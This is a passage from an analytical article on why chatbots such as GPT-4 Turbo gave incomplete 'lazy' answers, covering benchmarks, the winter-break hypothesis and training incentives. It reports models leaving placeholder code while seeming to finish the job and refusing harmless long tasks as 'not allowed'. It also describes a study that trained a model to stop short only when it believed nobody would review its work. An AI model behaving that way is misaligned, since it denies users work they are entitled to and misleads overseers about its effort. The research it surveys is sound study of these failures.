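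The column for correct edits gives the January verdict some support. The January model made fewer formatting errors than the November one but still completed fewer tasks, so broken diffs are unlikely to explain its lower score, though missing code could. The April model, by contrast, broke the format more often than either of its predecessors, and with search/replace it followed the format on hardly any tasks, so much of its failure may have had nothing to do with laziness.

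A count of lazy comments would have helped decide between these readings. Aider's benchmark software records that count separately from the pass rate, but Gauthier's reports on the January and April models give only the scores. Because the models failed more often on tasks designed to provoke laziness, he inferred that they were lazier.

The benchmark is limited evidence against OpenAI's undocumented claim that the January model was more thorough. Gauthier published his tasks, checks and software, so others could repeat his runs and look for mistakes. But his test covers one programming language and one kind of job, in a layout that few ChatGPT users ever saw, so it can't show how often people received placeholders or whether they received fewer after January. OpenAI may have been right about the average request, but any improvement did not extend to every kind of coding. In at least one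 realistic setting, with the edit format that worked best with the November model, developers who switched to the new snapshot would probably have been worse off.

### What became of the behaviour

Later models did much better on the same tasks. The scores below are all for search/replace blocks, the format in which the November GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%.

| Model | Tasks completed | Edits in the correct format |
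|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 72.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 62.9% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 64.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 49.4% | 89.9% |
| o1-preview | 75.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 92.1% | 91.0% |

A high score on this test is easier to interpret than a low one. The October version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only seven of the 89 tasks, so it can have omitted a large part of the method in at most seven. The failures behind a score of 49% could have many causes. The August version of GPT-4o, for example, followed the edit format far more reliably than the first version but completed fewer tasks.

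The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite problem from GPT-4 Turbo. In Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024), Gauthier reported that it could easily write more good code than would fit in one reply of about 4,000 tokens. The output limit caused any unfinished replies, so asking the model to try harder would not have helped.

The leaderboard stops with the models of late 2024. Aider has tested some later models on a different benchmark, which has 225 harder Exercism exercises in six programming languages. It publishes the number of lazy comments for each run, and in the results up to November 2025 nearly every model left none. OpenAI's GPT-5 left three at its high reasoning setting, none at medium and one at low. The highest counts, six and eight, came from two pairings in which one model planned the change and another wrote the edits.

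A model with a low count, or even a count of zero, could still skip code in large files, because Exercism exercises ask for short programs. GPT-4 Turbo itself was lazy on only two or three of the 133 exercises that Gauthier used in 2023, or about 2%. At that rate, it would have left placeholders on roughly four of the 225 newer exercises, about as many as GPT-5 did at its high setting.

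## Whether the model had changed, and the December hypothesis

Gauthier's tests showed that GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in code it only had to copy. They did not settle whether ChatGPT had got worse in November, as many users believed. Three statements about that month seem hard to reconcile:

1. In late November, ChatGPT did less of the work than users were used to.
2. OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November.
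3. A model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed will give the same range of answers to the same input.

Either the users were wrong about the decline, or something other than an update after 11 November made the difference.

### Ways out of the puzzle

The simplest explanation is that users were comparing GPT-4 Turbo with the model it had replaced. Mollick compared his results with those from July, and Hartford compared his with those from a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's denial covered only the period after 11 November, so all three statements can be true. Aider's results give this explanation modest support, because the June model probably did better than the November one on files that fitted in its context window. The wave of complaints came two to three weeks after the launch, which counts slightly against this explanation, though OpenAI had said that such faults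 can take a long time to notice.

ChatGPT's hidden system prompt could also have changed while the weights stayed the same. In December an X user, Dylan Patel, published what he said was the prompt and claimed that its 1,700 tokens had made ChatGPT worse than it was six months before. A Korean forum post, *ChatGPT의 게으름은 무려 1,700 토큰짜리 시스템 프롬프트 때문이라는 주장이 제기됨*, reproduced the text. Patel suggested that anyone could extract the prompt in the same way, but Card called this suggestion misleading in *chatgpt prompt speculations*. However, the text resembles one dated eight days earlier, which omarbadran posted in *ChatGPT w/ GPT4 system prompt*. Both texts contain the date, a knowledge cutoff of April 2023 and nearly identical instructions for running Python, so ChatGPT probably did not invent them.

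ChatGPT's long prompt in December is still weak evidence about the cause. Testing Patel's claim would require comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without that prompt, or at least comparing them with its answers under the July prompt. ChatGPT's prompt also can't explain the placeholders Gauthier counted, because he used the API.

People may also have begun to ask for more. GPT-4 Turbo's larger context window let them submit longer files, and it tended to do incomplete work on those. Familiarity could also have made its flaws more noticeable. During an earlier round of complaints, in July, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were "seeing more of the flaws now that the novelty has worn off". Neither explanation fits Mollick's experience, because he had repeated his own earlier analyses.

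Chance and publicity alone could have produced many of the complaints. If 100,000 people ask for a long program in one week and the model leaves gaps in 2% of its answers, 2,000 people have something to post even if the model hasn't changed, and publicity makes them more likely to post it. Results also vary from day to day. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of deployed models, recorded OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of the older GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 and behind it on 23 and 26 August. Someone who tried both models on only one of those days could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

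The third statement is also less secure than it looks, because users deal with a service and not just a set of weights. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months, 6,930 times in all. They found no overall decline, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in its average score. They suggested that providers may take shortcuts when their servers are busy, but only as a possible cause. Each cycle moved the score by less than two points out of 100 in either direction, and they tested only one problem, so the result needs confirming on other tasks.

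*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a clearer case, from a study that put the same questions to several chatbots every day. On most days, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, and its comments averaged 71 characters. On six days in September, it gave the end of August instead, and its comments averaged 82.5 characters, 16% more. On one day in the middle of that period, both the date and the length went back to normal. Something about the system offered under that name had apparently changed, and users could have found out only by asking the model about itself.

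A company can therefore truthfully deny having updated a model even when its users are right that the answers have changed, though none of this shows that OpenAI's servers behaved differently in November 2023. In 2026, one vendor at first could not reproduce faults that turned out to be real.

### A change in behaviour or a loss of ability

Users had argued over a supposed decline in GPT-4 once before. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots, and many readers took their results as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. For the coding test, they took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and asked for "the code only". They submitted each reply unedited to LeetCode's automatic judge.

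| | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that passed as written | 52% | 10% |
| Replies that passed once the researchers removed any text that was not code | 52% | 70% |

The June model had put triple quotation marks before and after its code, probably so that a chat window would display it properly. Python rejects these marks, so even correct programs failed. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* raised this objection to the first version of the study, in which the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct without the marks. The second row of the table comes from a later version. With only 50 problems, the rise from 26 passes to 35 could be luck, but it is no evidence that the June model had become worse at programming.

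The article's main point was that a model's behaviour is different from its capability. Post-training affects which abilities a model uses in response to a given prompt, so it can change behaviour a great deal without removing any abilities. For users, the effect may be much the same as if the model had lost an ability, because a prompt that used to work no longer does.

The study's results on prime numbers show how hard it can be to tell a change in behavior from a change in capability. Chen and colleagues first asked only about prime numbers. When AI as Normal Technology tested composite (non-prime) numbers, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". On that evidence, neither could do the task.

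Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test, and the March model still did much better, getting 84% right against 51%. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. AI as Normal Technology had left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most random composites have a small factor, such as 2, 3 or 5. A model that checks only small factors will get most of them right.

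The prompt told both models to think step by step, but the June model had stopped writing out the steps. Its replies averaged 3.9 characters, about enough for a bare "No", while the March model's averaged 638. Writing out the steps accounted for most of the March model's advantage, since it scored only 60% without the instruction. The June model's behavior is quite close to what people later called laziness. It reduced accuracy as well as detail, because a model of this kind does much of its reasoning in the text it writes.

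Chen and colleagues tested neither GPT-4 Turbo nor ChatGPT itself, so their figures are not direct evidence about the November model. But the figures show that two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart could differ greatly in how they followed a simple instruction. The best evidence that the November model still had the ability comes from Aider, where its score tripled when Gauthier changed only the format of the edits.

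### The winter break hypothesis

In December some users suggested that if people write less, or less carefully, as the holidays approach, a model trained on their text might have learned to do the same when its system prompt gives a December date. This would explain how the model's behavior could change while its weights stayed the same.

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea through the API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo one coding task, a piece of machine learning to write without libraries, under two system prompts. One prompt put the date in May and the other in December. Willison reproduced his results:

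| | May prompt | December prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 477 | 477 |
| Average length | 4,298 characters | 4,086 characters |

The December replies were 212 characters shorter on average, or 4.9%. Lynch reported a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that if the date made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million tests.

A tiny p-value does not mean a large effect. With 477 replies per month, this one corresponds to a t-statistic (the difference divided by its margin of uncertainty, the standard error) of about 5.2. Dividing the difference by the typical spread of the replies instead gives the standardized effect:

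d ≈ 5.2 × √(2 ÷ 477) ≈ 0.34

Individual replies therefore varied in length by about 630 characters either side of the average, three times the gap between the two monthly averages. If you picked one reply from each month at random, the May reply would be longer only about 59% of the time. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, argued that users would not notice such a small difference, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, and these figures support his argument.

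Matei Zaharia, one of the researchers behind the drift study, told CIO Dive that the text in the training data might be less detailed in December, but that the effect was small and "could well just be due to chance". The training data explanation is possible, but his point about chance confuses the size of an effect with its certainty. Even a small difference can be very unlikely to arise by chance if the sample is large enough.

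### Arawjo's replication

Arawjo ran the test himself with N = 240 and found no significant difference. He also objected to Lynch's method because the lengths did not follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that textbooks assume for a t-test. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* concluded that Lynch's test was invalid.

Rejecting the t-test because reply lengths don't follow a bell curve is too harsh. The test compares averages, and the average of several hundred replies follows a bell curve closely even when the individual lengths do not. The test becomes unreliable mainly when samples are small or a few values are extremely large, and GPT-4 Turbo's output limit ruled out extremely long replies. With 477 replies per month, the shape of the distribution could have altered the p-value somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have created an effect this strong.

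The failure to replicate is a more serious problem, though how serious depends on what N = 240 means. It could mean 240 replies for each month, or 240 in total, with 120 for each month. The table gives the chance that a repeat of the test would reach the usual 5% level of significance. The last column uses the low end of the 95% confidence interval around Lynch's result, in case he overestimated the effect.

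| Replies per month | If the effect is 0.34 | If the effect is 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 96% | 63% |
| 120 | 74% | 37% |
| 80 | 57% | 26% |

With 240 replies per month, Arawjo should almost certainly have found an effect as large as Lynch's. With 120, he had about one chance in four of missing it. The row for 80 covers another attempt, which used that many replies per month and got a p-value of about 0.089, according to a second-hand summary, the Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*. A sample that small would miss a real effect of 0.34 more than four times in ten, so the result is weak evidence either way. The attempt may also not be independent of Arawjo's, because the person who ran it used ChainForge, a tool Arawjo created.

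Even if Arawjo had found no difference at all in 240 replies per month, pooling those replies with Lynch's would still leave a gap of about 140 characters, too large to attribute to chance. But Lynch's p-value accounts only for random variation within his own test, not for a quirk of his prompt or, if he collected one month's replies after the other's, a difference in how OpenAI's servers were running. A second person's test checks for such problems, and in Arawjo's the effect did not reappear. According to the Ximalaya summary, a run like Lynch's cost about $28, so someone could have settled the matter cheaply.

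### Why the effect could not explain the complaints

Even if Lynch was right, his missing 212 characters amount to perhaps five or six lines of code in a reply of more than a hundred. Fewer comments in the code could account for that difference. Other users complained of larger omissions. Dobos and Hartford were missing the working parts of their programs, and Krishnan got only three lines of a table.

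However, a few very bad replies could explain the gap in average length. If a lazy reply was half the normal length, about one extra lazy reply in every ten under the December prompt could account for the whole gap. Lynch's averages cannot exclude this, because he measured length and did not report how many replies contained placeholders. Even then, the date would have had no effect for nine users in ten.

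The timing doesn't fit the December hypothesis either. Krishnan and Mollick complained on 28 November, when ChatGPT's prompt still gave a November date, and Lynch did not test that month. A seasonal effect should also have faded in the new year, but developers kept complaining, and the January and April 2024 snapshots did no better on Aider's main test.

### Later tests of the date

Researchers have since studied the effect of the date more thoroughly, though with other models and without repeating Lynch's test. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, ran nine models on standard tests and changed only the date in the system prompt, from 1 January to 31 December 2024. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 4.8 percentage points and reached 7.3, or 12 problems. (Picking the two extremes from a whole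 year makes the effect look larger than it would on two ordinary days.)

These differences showed no seasonal pattern. On multiple-choice questions, the typical correlation between accuracy and the time of year was 0.02, which is practically zero. Across pairs of models, both scores moved in the same direction on a given date 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. If models had generally learned to do less work in December, their scores should have dropped together. This evidence is indirect, because a model that answers with a single letter has little opportunity to leave work unfinished.

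Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured answer length in *The Date You Didn't Set*. They gave six smaller models the same questions under nine dates between 2024 and 2026, and had the models always choose the most likely next token so that only the date could alter the answer. Changing the date changed the length of an answer by 5% on average for the steadiest model and 27% for the least steady, making some answers longer and others shorter. The month made the most difference for Meta's Llama models, while the year made the most difference for Mistral's model and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

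Given these results, Lynch may well have found a real effect of the date on one particular task, unrelated to the holidays. He collected 954 replies, but to only one prompt and under only two dates. If almost any change of date slightly shifts the answer to a particular question, a 5% gap between May and December is unremarkable, and May and August might have differed just as much.

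## How training can teach a model to stop short

GPT-4 Turbo could often write the code it left out, so its training may well have taught it to leave code out by default. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but researchers have studied several possible causes in other models and found that some do lead to short or incomplete answers.

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model example requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program, such as a set of tests for code, or a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer.

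### Short example answers

A model fine-tuned only on short answers may be unable to write long ones, even if its pretraining data included whole books. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words. The longest answers were around 2,000 words, although no reply had hit an output limit. When asked for more than 10,000 words, the models refused more often, which made the average answer shorter.

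To find the cause, they fine-tuned GLM-4-9B on 180,000 chat examples, after removing every answer above a certain length:

| Longest example answer | Examples kept | Longest answers from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words added only about 2% more examples but doubled the length the model could reach. The researchers then produced 6,000 much longer examples by having GPT-4o plan each text and write it paragraph by paragraph. Models trained with these added wrote more than 10,000 words in one reply, so they had evidently needed only a modest number of long examples.

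This is good evidence about essays, but it explains only part of what users saw in 2023. Two thousand words is roughly 2,700 tokens, and many of the unfinished replies were far shorter. Many of the methods in Aider's refactoring test were only a few hundred tokens long, and GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in these too.

Training examples can also shorten answers that are far below a length limit. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), researchers selected training data that made models more concise when answering questions about images. At least 98% of the reduction in length came from shorter answers rather than extra refusals. The models' accuracy remained competitive, so a model can learn to be brief without leaving out what the user needs.

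Training a model on examples that stop halfway is a more direct way to teach it to stop short. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, to create models with known faults for testing an auditing method. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, on tasks with eight to 14 simple items. The example answers covered every item if the system prompt said that someone would review the replies, but stopped after 25–60% of the items if it said that nobody would. In one example, the user wants ten customer messages sorted into categories, and the answer sorts six and ends without comment.

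Training the model took about 7,200 examples and at most two and a half hours on one processor. So a developer can train a model to cut lists short, and can limit this behavior to certain circumstances. This doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect by accident.

Leaving lists unfinished was also harder to teach than the other faults in the study, such as agreeing with bad arguments. In a later test, Kane and colleagues retrained their models on open examples of each fault, adjusting only 5% of the parameters. All five models struggled to learn to leave lists unfinished, including the one that already did so when it expected no review. The researchers suspect that the list format caused the difficulty.

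### Code that leaves parts out

Pretraining data also contains a lot of incomplete code. Programming tutorials and forum answers may show only the lines under discussion, with an ellipsis in place of the rest. This suits readers who already have the rest of the program. A model that copies this pattern when someone asks for a complete file produces placeholder code.

In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman described pretraining as imitation of everything on the web, including code. Schulman, who led OpenAI's post-training work, did not mention placeholders. Gauthier's results fit the explanation that models learn placeholders from code in their training data, since GPT-4 Turbo left fewer lazy comments when it wrote diffs, a format in which an ellipsis would normally be an error. But there seems to be no published experiment that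 removed such code from the training data and checked whether the placeholders disappeared.

A bigger problem is that this explanation doesn't account for differences between models. The June version of GPT-4 had presumably learned from much the same tutorials as the November model, so any difference between them would have to come from post-training, which perhaps did less to suppress the habit in November.

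Placeholders could also pass from one model to the next. Schulman suspected that some of the people hired to write or label training data pasted the task into a chatbot and submitted its answer, and he offered this as a reason why chatbots share verbal habits such as the word "delve". If this happened with programming tasks, a model could have been trained to imitate another model's unfinished code.

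### What raters reward

Raters who compare answers might prefer the shorter one. Schulman said someone who has to wait for the text to appear will want the model to get to the point. Ma and Liu suggest that raters may have favoured short answers to save reading time. A rater who reads code without running it might also be happy with a tidy outline.

Most of the published evidence points the other way. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning on three sets of preferences. In all three, the preferred answer was slightly more often the longer one, and training made the model's answers longer:

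| Source of the preferences | Average answer before | Average answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of answers to general questions | 100 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Votes on technical answers from the Stack Exchange forums | 203 tokens | 257 tokens |
| Automatically generated conversations | 59 tokens | 94 tokens |

For the general questions, length accounted for nearly all of the improvement in reward. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length, and the results were almost as good. Judges preferred the new model's answers to the original's 56% of the time, against 58% with the normal reward. (The judges were themselves language models, which may favour long answers.)

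Schulman also thought that biases in labelling could make models wordy, and that people often like "big info dumps". Patel complained that chatbots said too much, only months after the complaints about laziness.

Still, these answers were short, and a model that learns to write 230 tokens instead of 100 has not necessarily learned to write out a 1,200-token program. Training could lengthen brief answers and still leave a model unlikely to write very long ones. That would fit the mixed complaints of late 2023, when some users got an essay instead of a summary and others got only three lines of a table.

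### Length penalties

Developers can counter wordiness by subtracting something from the reward for every token. The simplest form of length penalty is:

reward = quality − λ × tokens

Here λ (lambda) is a small number that sets the price of a token. Suppose a model writes two answers to a request for a program. One contains the full code, takes 1,200 tokens and gets a quality score of 0.90. The other has placeholders, takes 300 tokens and gets 0.70. (These figures are invented.)

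| λ | Reward for the full code | Reward for the placeholder version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.0001 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.0002 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.0003 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The full program scores 0.20 higher and is 900 tokens longer, so the two rewards are equal when λ is 0.20 ÷ 900, or about 0.00022. Above that value, training favours the version with placeholders, even though the grader still scores the full program higher.

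The break-even point falls as the task gets longer. If the full program took 4,000 tokens and everything else stayed the same, the placeholder version would score higher once λ passed about 0.00005. A penalty that only trims padding from ordinary answers could therefore teach a model to skip parts of long ones. This matches Aider's tests, where GPT-4 Turbo was rarely lazy on short exercises.

The grader matters as much as the penalty. If it missed the placeholders and gave that version 0.88, a λ of only about 0.00002 would be enough for that version to score higher. If it ran the program and gave it zero for failing, λ would have to exceed 0.001. Some measures of quality do miss this kind of fault. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) shortened answers by making the end-of-reply token more likely, and many broke off in mid-sentence but still passed an automatic test of similarity.

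Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty on their small model by adding (1 − length ÷ N) × σ to the reward, where N is the longest answer they wanted and σ is the typical spread of the rewards. This is the simple formula with λ = σ ÷ N, plus a constant that doesn't affect how answers rank. Training failed with two of their three sets of preferences. With the third, answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 without the penalty and 59 before reinforcement learning.

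On this evidence, a length penalty removes some of the length that reinforcement learning adds. A penalty could explain GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour only if it overcorrected, at least on long tasks. Developers have a reason to use one. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a penalty wrote answers that rapidly grew longer because longer answers earned more reward. But OpenAI has not said whether it used a length penalty for GPT-4 Turbo, or how large any penalty was.

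### The "Quantifying Laziness" experiment

Ma and Liu proposed the same overcorrection in December 2025 to explain why GPT-4o had given them a short list and a short essay. They also asked GPT-4o to explain five topics in quantum mechanics, and it missed two.

A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote only 130 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay, then 712 when told to be exhaustive. Ma and Liu conclude that the models could write longer answers but that training had biased them toward short ones.

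The first conclusion is reasonable for the essays, though 712 words is well short of 1,000. The second goes beyond what they tested, because they did not train a model, vary a reward or examine any training data. A shortage of long examples could have produced the same answers.

The measure of completeness is also weak. It mainly checks whether expected keywords or ideas appear, and it gave GPT-4o's list a score of 0.90 even though three of the eight challenges were missing. The experiment shows that these models can fall far short of a request, but it includes too few answers to show how often they do.

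### Penalties in reasoning models and agents

Length penalties became common with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) reports, for example, that Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 was trained with a penalty on the longer of several responses to the same question. The paper also describes ThinkPrune, a method that cut off any response that passed a maximum length. A response cut off this way usually contained no answer and so earned no reward. ThinkPrune's researchers lowered the maximum in steps.

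These systems often apply the penalty only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a version in which a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length, where γ (gamma) is the penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns zero. Under this rule, a working 1,200-token program scores higher than a broken placeholder version as long as γ is below about 0.0008, nearly four times the break-even point in the earlier example.

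*Think Dense, Not Long* nevertheless reports that combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't adjust for how hard a problem is. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes such losses to poor optimisation rather than to the penalty itself. Its method cut output length by more than 70% with a simple length cutoff and was still more accurate than earlier methods.

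That result is the best evidence that a model can learn to write much less without doing worse. But it concerns reasoning, where the user mainly wants the final answer and loses little if the steps before it are shorter. When a user asks for a long program or a 50-row table, they want the full text, and a test of final answers can't show whether a model would leave part of it out.

Some reward schemes could encourage a model to stop early even without a penalty for each token. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a response that exceeds the maximum length scores −1, which is worse than the score for a wrong answer. A model that is unlikely to finish within the limit therefore does better to give a short wrong answer than to keep going. Training can also shorten responses without any length rule. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as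 Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded only for results gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its responses shrank to almost zero length.

A penalty on effort may discourage coding agents from doing necessary work. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) provides a rare measurement of this in an agent that judges code. In a comparison run with a constant length penalty, the agent's median number of turns fell from ten to seven, and its success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The drop in success is small and could partly be chance, but the researchers warn that a constant penalty can cut exploration short. Their own method penalises only unusually long runs that score at least 0.9, and only on tasks where at least a quarter of the attempts share the top score.

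*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, also limits the penalty to successful runs. The agent gets the full reward if it solves the task within a set number of tokens, and gradually less if it needs more. It gets 0.5 if it solves the task but runs into a limit, and zero if it fails. The agent can't increase its reward by leaving out necessary code to save tokens, provided the tests fail without that code.

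A commercial example is Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's own coding agent. Cursor adds up the agent's tokens, tool calls and turns, with different weights, to get a measure of effort, x. The penalty is:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

The settings k and q control how the curve bends. The penalty for a little more effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), so it falls as the job gets longer. For example, if k were 1 and q were 0.5, extra effort after 99 units would be penalized a tenth as much as at the start. Cursor wanted the agent to be quick on easy requests without rushing hard ones. The curve also reduces the weakness of the simple formula, which gives the model the most reason to skip work on long tasks.

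Cursor reports that the agent learned efficient habits from length penalties, such as making several tool calls at once. Cursor also penalises the agent for leaving its own to-do items unfinished, which suggests the company did not trust a reward for good code to prevent every kind of incomplete work.

### Rewards for single messages

A model can also get a good score for a message that leaves the job unfinished. Suppose a user asks for a program and the model replies with a clear plan and an offer to write the code next. If the grader scores only that message, the model loses no points for making the user ask again.

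Schulman told Patel that OpenAI did tend to train models on one message at a time, but he thought this made answers longer. A rater who sees only one message will probably prefer an answer that tries to cover everything, because a short reply with an invitation to follow up looks incomplete beside it. For ordinary questions, this kind of training should therefore discourage the behaviour users complained about.

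The explanation is more convincing for long projects. Schulman said that most training data at the time consisted of single steps, and he expected models to get better at whole coding projects once developers trained them on those. A model that has rarely practised the later stages of a job may stop after the first, or get stuck. Developers have since moved in this direction. Cursor, for example, bases the reward for everything its agent writes in a session on the final result.

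However, training doesn't have to run every job to its end. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) trained a small coding agent on unfinished runs, scoring each one by predicting whether it would succeed. The agent solved 51.6% of the tasks on a standard software-repair test, compared with 49.7% for an agent trained on complete runs. The difference is small, but it suggests that rewarding partial work does no harm if the reward reflects whether the whole job is likely to succeed.

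### Safety training

Krishnan blamed safety work for the refusals and the three-line table he posted in November 2023. On this theory, a model taught to decline dangerous requests may learn to decline too readily and turn down harmless work that is merely long or difficult. One reply he complained about, reprinted by Digital Trends, was that opening a Python file was "not allowed", which sounds more like a rule than a lack of space.

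Schulman recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or ordered a car when they could do neither. OpenAI wrote a small number of examples, about 30 as he remembered, in which the model explained that it lacked the ability. The model then applied the lesson to many other abilities that the examples had not covered. A few badly chosen examples might similarly teach a model to claim limits it doesn't have.

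But Schulman was describing a success, and he did not say the model had applied the lesson too broadly. His examples also taught the model to be honest about its abilities, which is different from refusing harmful requests. There is no direct evidence that safety training makes models cut harmless work short. *LIFEBENCH* even found that a model with no post-training refused tasks because of their length.

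The explanation also fits refusals much better than placeholders. A model that refuses to convert a file because it is too long may be overapplying its training on when to decline. But a model that agrees to move a function and then leaves out its body has not declined the task, and moving a function raises no safety concern.

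## Cost, speed and product settings as causes

A company can also shorten its model's answers without retraining it, by changing a limit, an instruction or a setting in the product. In late 2023 many ChatGPT users suspected OpenAI of doing this to save money. No direct evidence has emerged that it did. But in 2026 Anthropic said that changes it had made to save time and tokens had made its coding agent worse.

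### The cost argument

The provider pays for the computing power used to generate every token, but a subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether replies are long or short. The provider therefore keeps more of the fee when replies are short, as long as customers don't leave.

However, a user who gets placeholders may repeat the request, and the model then has to process the conversation again and write the code anyway. In the invented example below, a user pastes in 2,000 tokens of code and needs a 1,200-token program back. The example uses OpenAI's API prices for GPT-4 Turbo as a rough stand-in for the company's costs.

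| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program at once | 2,000 | 1,200 | 5.6 cents |
| Placeholder version, and the user gives up | 2,000 | 300 | 2.9 cents |
| Placeholder version, then the full program | 4,300 | 1,500 | 8.8 cents |

The placeholder version saves the provider 2.7 cents if the user gives up, but costs it an extra 3.2 cents if the user insists on the full code. On these figures, the provider saves money only if fewer than about 46% of users insist.

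Message caps strengthen the incentive. ChatGPT subscribers could send GPT-4 only a limited number of messages every few hours, and each follow-up counted toward the limit. If a user always reached the cap and always had to ask twice, the average message in this example would cost OpenAI 4.4 cents instead of 5.6. OpenAI would therefore have saved money by giving its heaviest users short replies, even if every short reply led to a second request.

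### What is known about 2023

GPT-4 Turbo's lower prices are poor evidence that OpenAI shortened the model's answers to save money. The new model was most likely cheaper to run, and if so, cutting each token would have saved OpenAI less than before.

The API is a better test of the cost argument because developers pay for every output token. If OpenAI's prices cover its costs, it earns less from a short reply. Yet Gauthier found placeholders in code that gpt-4-1106-preview wrote through the API. This weakens the cost argument but doesn't refute it. OpenAI may have trained one model for both ChatGPT and the API with subscribers in mind, and any length penalty it used in training would then have affected developers too.

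The output limit also capped the cost of each answer, but it can't account for replies that ended long before they reached it.

OpenAI denied in December that the behaviour was intentional, and then released the January snapshot to reduce it. The release is consistent with the denial, but a company that had been saving money this way might also have backed down once customers complained. The only evidence that OpenAI was deliberately saving money in 2023 is that it had a plausible motive.

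### The Claude Code complaint of April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In early April 2026, the user StellarAccident complained on its GitHub page that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the user as Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, who had linked to that GitHub account in a LinkedIn post.

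Her complaint came with an analysis of 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. The files contained 234,760 tool calls, which are requests an agent makes to take actions such as reading a file or running a command.

| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
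| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Laurenzo did not write the analysis herself. benvanik (2026) posted the same analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explained that Claude had produced it from his data. It ends with a note in the name of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that the complaint is about, asking Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think". A commenter in a Hacker News thread, *Issue*, quoted the note and found it ironic that people had used a tool that couldn't think to write a report about it.

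The analysis contains some small errors. For example, it lists 5 p.m. as the hour with the least thinking, although its table has a lower figure for 7 p.m. Such errors can't explain a fall from 6.6 reads per edit to 2.0, but they are a reason not to rely on the more detailed figures.

The small baseline sample is a more serious weakness. The earliest period had 72 edits to unread files, which were 6.2% of its edits. That implies a total of only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the later periods. According to benvanik, Claude had deleted most of his January logs. Anthropic also launched Opus 4.6 in February, so the earliest sessions came from a different model.

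He also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. An agent that works on unfamiliar code with less supervision might need more correction even if the model stays the same.

### How the analysis measured thinking

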